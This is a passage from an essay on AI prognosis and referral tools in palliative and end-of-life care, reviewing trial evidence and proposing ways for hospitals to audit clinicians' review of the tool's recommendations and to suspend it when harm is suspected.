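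The trial covered 14,607 patients and had a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinics eventually get the tool, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Clinicians recorded a conversation at 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients when they had the tool, compared with 3.6% when they didn't. Most of that gain lasted. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 13.5% with the tool and 3.4% without it after 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. Clinicians also talked more often to patients the model hadn't flagged, perhaps because they had got used to thinking about prognosis.

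A prompt like this can use a low threshold because a false alarm does little harm. Of the 2,261 patients in the high-risk group, 795 had died by the end of follow-up. If their oncologists had treated the same flag as a reason to stop treatment, they would also have stopped it for the other 1,466 patients, nearly two-thirds of the group, who were still alive at that point.

The effect in hospital wards was smaller. The 44% rise in consultations mentioned at the start comes from a Mayo Clinic trial that Wilson, Ramar and colleagues report in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*. The trial ran for 15 months in 12 nursing units, a mix of cardiology, critical care and oncology according to the protocol, *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*. The researchers randomised 2,544 patients but analysed only 1,717, and called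 their evidence on readmissions exploratory.

Mayo Clinic is less cautious in announcing a later version of the tool, built with the company Bayesian Health. It says the earlier version reduced readmissions by 25% at 60 days and 28% at 90 days. But the trial reported odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.72, which measure the change in the odds of readmission, not in the rate. If 30% of patients would normally return to hospital, an odds ratio of 0.75 would lower that to about 24%, a fall of roughly a fifth. The new version may do better or worse, but we can't tell which from the old trial.

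How the prompt reaches people seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the prediction. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) studied 562 people with advanced lung or digestive cancers at 15 clinics in Tennessee. The algorithm added up points for risk factors from a guideline and used no machine learning. Staff checked each score against the patient's chart. At clinics with the new system, a nurse then phoned the patient to offer a palliative care appointment, unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at those clinics saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% elsewhere. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* enrolled 34,239 people, selected by age and diagnosis. Ordering the consultation automatically raised the consultation rate from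 16.6% to 43.9%.

Adding more prompts achieves much less. By the next Pennsylvania trial, the text reminders had become routine, so they served as the comparison. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) added weekly peer comparisons for clinicians, a short questionnaire for patients, or both. Neither addition helped on its own, but together they raised the share of high-risk patients with a recorded conversation from 11.2% to 14.1%.

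A documented conversation may also have been a poor one. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians. In the randomised trials, prompts roughly doubled the odds that staff would document a discussion, though none of those trials had a low risk of bias. Only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication, and both found an improvement.

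### Whether patients got the care they wanted

Some of these tools seem to change treatment. In the longer Pennsylvania study, 7.5% of patients who died in the period with prompts had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% in the period without prompts. Manz and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.25, but the raw percentages give about 0.70, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Among patients the model flagged, the rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which wasn't statistically significant. The prompts made no clear difference to hospice use, intensive care admissions or deaths in hospital.

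The fall in Tennessee was larger, from 16.1% to 6.5%, but that compares 14 of 87 deaths with 6 of 92.

Giving fewer cancer drugs in the last two weeks of life is usually an improvement, because they rarely help by then. But by this measure, a patient who wanted to try everything and didn't get to also counts as a success. When Takvorian and colleagues surveyed patients, 62.1% of those who answered were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer.

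None of the Pennsylvania cancer trials measured whether treatment matched what patients wanted. Parikh and colleagues came closer by asking about quality of life and whether patients felt heard and understood. They found no improvement in either, although only 78 patients answered any of the questions at 24 weeks.

*Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis by Hou and colleagues. It covered seven American trials of hospital alerts, in which software searched electronic health records for patients who might need palliative care. In two trials with 15,898 patients, do-not-resuscitate records were 22% more common with the alerts. Deaths in hospital were 13% more common, a result of borderline statistical significance. Families' reports of whether care matched the patient's goals didn't differ, but only 262 people took part in the trials that measured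 this.

The meta-analysis attributes the extra deaths to earlier recognition that patients were dying and more use of comfort care. That is plausible, since someone who would have died in a nursing home a week later might instead die in hospital with better pain relief. But the counts of documents and deaths would look the same if a few patients who could have recovered had received comfort care instead.

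The trial closest to the situation of the man on the ventilator, *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, used no AI. Doctors in 17 intensive care units received prompts in the electronic record to enter their own six-month forecast, to note whether they had offered comfort-focused care, or to do both. All the patients had been on ventilators for at least 48 hours. Doctors who were prompted only about comfort care ordered it after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. Mortality didn't change. Only two of the 22 secondary outcomes changed, and chance alone could easily produce one, so the finding isn't firm. Still, a prompt may bring forward an irreversible decision without recommending it, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that a tool "only starts a conversation".

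We may learn more from a randomised trial at six Penn hospitals. PAIR Center's *A Pragmatic Clinical Trial To Improve Inpatient Palliative Care Delivery* describes an alert based on a patient's predicted prognosis. The trial's main outcome is the number of days patients spend alive and out of hospital over six months. This is a good choice because a wrongful death lowers that number, whereas the same death could improve a simple count of hospital days. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah lists changes in code status among the other outcomes. The researchers don't appear to have published results yet.

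### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The easiest measure for a hospital to collect is the override rate, which is how often clinicians reject the tool's recommendations. This rate varies widely. Penn Medicine reports that in a pilot of Palliative Connect, the system now in the six-hospital trial, doctors declined about 43% of the consultations it triggered. In Tennessee, clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients, or about 10%.

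The Pennsylvania doctors weren't necessarily more alert to errors. Some declined because they thought they were already meeting the patient's needs, which isn't a model error. The Tennessee clinicians had fewer errors to catch because staff had already removed inaccurate scores. They also had to give a reason if they opted out.

A reviewer's rejection rate is a poor measure of how carefully they review, even when the tool and the patients are the same. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 200 cases. One reviewer examines each case and rejects 14 recommendations, 4 of them wrong. Another has the same rejection rate but picks the 14 at random.

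| | Examines each case | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 14 of 200 (7%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0.7 of 10 on average (7%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10 of 190 (5%) | 13.3 of 190 on average (7%) |

The random reviewer would still catch at least one error in about half of such runs. So when a hospital tells inspectors that a doctor once spotted a dangerous mistake, the doctor may have caught it by luck.

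Even the better reviewer's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, because there were only ten errors to find. She missed six of them, which would be alarming if the errors were recommendations to turn off ventilators.

There is no correct override rate to aim for. A perfect reviewer would reject 15% of recommendations from a tool that was wrong in 30 of 200 cases, and 1% if it was wrong in two. A target could harm patients, because a doctor who was short of it at the end of the month might reject a few sound recommendations to continue treatment. Hospitals should at least count rejected recommendations to continue treatment separately from rejected recommendations to withdraw it, since mistakes in the two have very different consequences.

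The reasons for overrides are more useful than the override rate. In Tennessee, the most common reasons were that the patient's symptoms or loss of function weren't severe enough (12 cases), that there was a practical obstacle (7), and that it was too early (7). A developer could use these reasons to adjust the tool's threshold or timing.

### What an audit can find

A hospital can't learn how many errors its reviewers miss unless it knows where some of the errors are, so it has to create errors or look for them. Most of the six parts of the audit below are ordinary quality-control methods, but nobody seems to have tested them together on decisions about life support.

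| Part of the audit | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases | How many planted errors reviewers catch, and how much good advice they reject | How they behave with a real patient on a busy night |
| Blinded re-review of a sample | Whether independent doctors would have made the same decision | Which decision was right |
| Time spent | Reviews too short to be real | Whether a long review was careful |
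| Results by patient group | Whether recommendations, rejections or withdrawals fall unevenly | Whether illness, wishes or bias explains the difference |
| Families' accounts | What relatives understood, and whether anyone asked what the patient valued | Whether the forecast was right |
| Review of every death after an AI-informed withdrawal | False facts, skipped steps and ignored wishes | Whether the patient would have lived |

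**Seeded cases** belong in a training copy of the software with no link to live records, because a false recommendation in a real patient's file could kill the patient. Each planted error should be one a careful doctor could find, such as a kidney result from another patient, a frailty score based on the patient's condition after pneumonia instead of before it, or an advance directive that the program didn't take into account. Picking a patient who recovered after a gloomy forecast isn't enough, since one recovery doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

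Five doctors could each judge 20 cases, four of them with planted errors. At 15 minutes per case, this would take each doctor about five hours and give the hospital 20 errors to score. If the pass mark is 14 errors caught, a unit that catches 80% of such errors on average would fail about 9% of the time, and one that catches half would pass about 6% of the time. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one careless doctor can account for several misses. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so a fail is stronger evidence about their everyday reviewing than a pass.

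Seeding has another limit. If the model gives a patient a 35% chance when the true chance is 60%, the notes may contain nothing that reveals the mistake. Even a conscientious reviewer can't be expected to catch it, so the hospital has to test the model separately.

For the **blinded re-review**, two doctors from another hospital read the notes without the AI's output, the final decision or the outcome. They shouldn't know that the patient died, because his death makes withdrawal look like the right choice. Deleting the AI's output doesn't always remove its influence, since the treating doctor may have repeated its reasoning in her notes. The outside doctors may also share her pessimism and make the same mistake.

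A small random sample of accepted recommendations will miss most of the wrong ones. In the example above, the better reviewer accepted 186 recommendations, including six wrong ones. If the hospital re-reviewed 20 of the 186, it would have only a 50% chance of including any of the six. It makes more sense to re-review every accepted recommendation to withdraw, before anyone acts on it if possible, and to sample the rest.

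The software's log records the **time** between opening a recommendation and accepting it. A doctor who accepted one after 40 seconds can't have examined the patient in that interval. But if she had already spent an hour with him and written down her own forecast, 40 seconds might be enough, so the auditor needs the whole sequence of events as well as the interval. A long interval is weak evidence of careful review, because the screen may have stayed open while she did something else, and doctors in the experiments on wrong advice followed that advice even when they had plenty of time.

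**Results by patient group** need interpretation as well as counting. In the Pennsylvania cancer trial, the prompts had a greater effect for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Conversations took place at 5.2% of their appointments with the tool and 0.9% without it. This is probably good, because these patients have tended to have fewer such conversations. If a tool that recommends withdrawal also had a greater effect for poorer patients, the hospital would need to find out whether they were hearing about more options or losing an option.

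Rates are hard to estimate for small groups of patients. If doctors withdrew treatment from 6 of 20 patients with a learning disability, the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results, and an auditor who can't wait for enough cases can read all 20 records.

Families' accounts are the best check on the doctor's note, which may record that relatives "agreed with the plan" when they had thought they had no choice. Someone from outside the unit could call the family about three months later and ask what they had expected to happen, whether they knew the team had used AI, and whether the decision fitted the patient as they knew them. The replies may be skewed, because the least satisfied relatives may refuse to talk or may be the only ones willing to. In Tennessee, about half of the patients who completed an initial questionnaire answered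 another at 24 weeks, and bereaved families might respond less often.

An auditor can also use the records to judge whether care matched a patient's wishes. *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* tried this with a sample of 109 seriously ill patients from three Pennsylvania hospitals. This method doesn't depend on who responds, but it can't be used if nobody wrote down the patient's goals.

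**Deaths after an AI-informed withdrawal** are few enough for a panel to review all of them. A withdrawal should count as AI-informed if anyone on the team looked at a forecast or recommendation before the decision, the same rule as for telling the family. The panel needs an outside doctor and at least one person who isn't a doctor. They read the record up to the hour of the withdrawal and ask whether the facts were right, whether the second opinion was independent, what the family knew, and whether more time could have helped.

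When treatment is withdrawn, the panel won't learn whether the patient would have survived, so it should also follow the patients whose doctors rejected a recommendation to withdraw it. If 5 of 14 such patients are alive six months later, the tool may be too pessimistic, although their doctors may have kept treating them because they looked better than the patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

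Developers are unlikely to supply such an audit. When Mora-Delgado and colleagues applied their checklist to four published studies of AI tools in palliative care, none reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling predictions or stated who would be answerable for the tool. CAPC's *How Mayo Clinic Adopted an Innovative AI Tool for Palliative Care Utilization* says that Mayo now tracks measures including palliative care orders, length of stay, readmissions and symptom burden. Those are reasonable for a tool that prompts a referral, but they wouldn't show how many wrong recommendations a reviewer had accepted.

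### A warning from insurance review

American health insurers also have people review software recommendations, and a current lawsuit concerns whether that review is real. The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

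The complaint alleges that the insurer used the program's estimates to override patients' own doctors and cut off payment, and that staff were under pressure to stay close to the estimates. It also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

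In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

Even if the alleged figures are accurate, the 90% applies only to appealed denials. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and at least 18 would succeed. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, but some patients may be too ill to appeal. Similarly, a hospital that examined only the AI recommendations its doctors had disputed wouldn't know how many of the others were wrong.

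The Medicare WISeR pilot began in January 2026 in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. The federal agency that runs Medicare says that a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The companies earn a share of the savings, and critics predict that this will encourage wrongful refusals. Requiring a clinician's decision doesn't rule this out, because the clinician could refuse payment without reviewing the case carefully. If clinicians rarely disagree with the software, its recommendations may be good, or the clinicians may be approving whatever it suggests.

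The man's doctor has examined him, knows his children and doesn't earn a share of the savings if he dies, whereas an insurance reviewer typically works from documents. But a patient can appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay, even if the delay harms him, and some errors are found that way. Nobody can appeal after a ventilator is turned off, so the hospital has to look for errors that nobody has reported.

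### When to suspend the tool

A hospital can suspend a tool like this with little disruption, because the doctor's own forecast, the second opinion and the family meetings all continue without it. The hospital should therefore suspend the tool when it suspects harm, without waiting for proof. Any doctor or nurse should be able to trigger a temporary stop, and the person who decides whether to restart the tool shouldn't be the one who bought it.

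Some problems justify stopping on the same day:

- A false fact from the tool, such as an invented statement about the patient's wishes, has influenced a decision to withdraw treatment.
- Staff are using a tool built to prompt conversations as a reason to stop treatment.
- The developer has changed the model, or the hospital has changed the data that go into it, and nobody has tested the new combination.
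- Nobody can reconstruct what the tool recommended, because the logs are missing.
- The unit no longer has enough senior staff to provide an independent second opinion.

After confirming even one false fact, staff should find every patient whose treatment is due to be withdrawn and repeat the review without the tool. The hospital doesn't yet know how many other false facts there are, and an error is still reversible for these patients.

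Other warning signs are numerical, so the hospital should set limits for them before it sees the results. If reviewers fail the seeded test, the cause may be their training or workload rather than the model. The hospital should still suspend the model, because its advice reaches patients through a review that isn't working.

Unexpected survivors are another signal. Suppose a model gives 40 patients a 2% chance of recovery and doctors continue to treat all of them. On average, 0.8 should recover. If the forecast is right, three or more would recover only about 5% of the time. The model may still be sound even if that happens, because these patients may have looked better at the bedside than their scores suggested. Checking this takes a few weeks, and nobody needs to see the model's forecasts during that time. A lack of unexpected survivors is little evidence that the model is accurate if doctors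 stopped treatment in nearly every patient with a low score.

A hospital could suspend a tool without switching it off by saving its forecasts where the treating team can't see them. In the first Pennsylvania trial, the model similarly identified high-risk patients during the control periods, but clinicians weren't shown the list. Clinicians' own pessimism would still affect who lives, but hidden forecasts couldn't add to it, so the outcomes would be a fairer test of the forecasts than before. Before restarting the tool, the hospital would want to identify the cause of the problem, fix it, run a new round of seeded cases that includes the error that got through, and see separate results for any affected group of patients.

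A hospital should also be willing to give up a tool that causes no obvious harm but doesn't help. Katherine Courtright, who led the work on Palliative Connect, says in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics* that researchers have to be ready to move on from models that "just don't move the needle". She was talking about tools that suggest a consultation. If a tool recommends withdrawing life support, the hospital should want evidence of a benefit before using it with any patient, and should drop it if that benefit doesn't appear in practice. Faster decisions and fewer days in intensive care wouldn't count as evidence of a benefit, because wrongful withdrawals would produce both.
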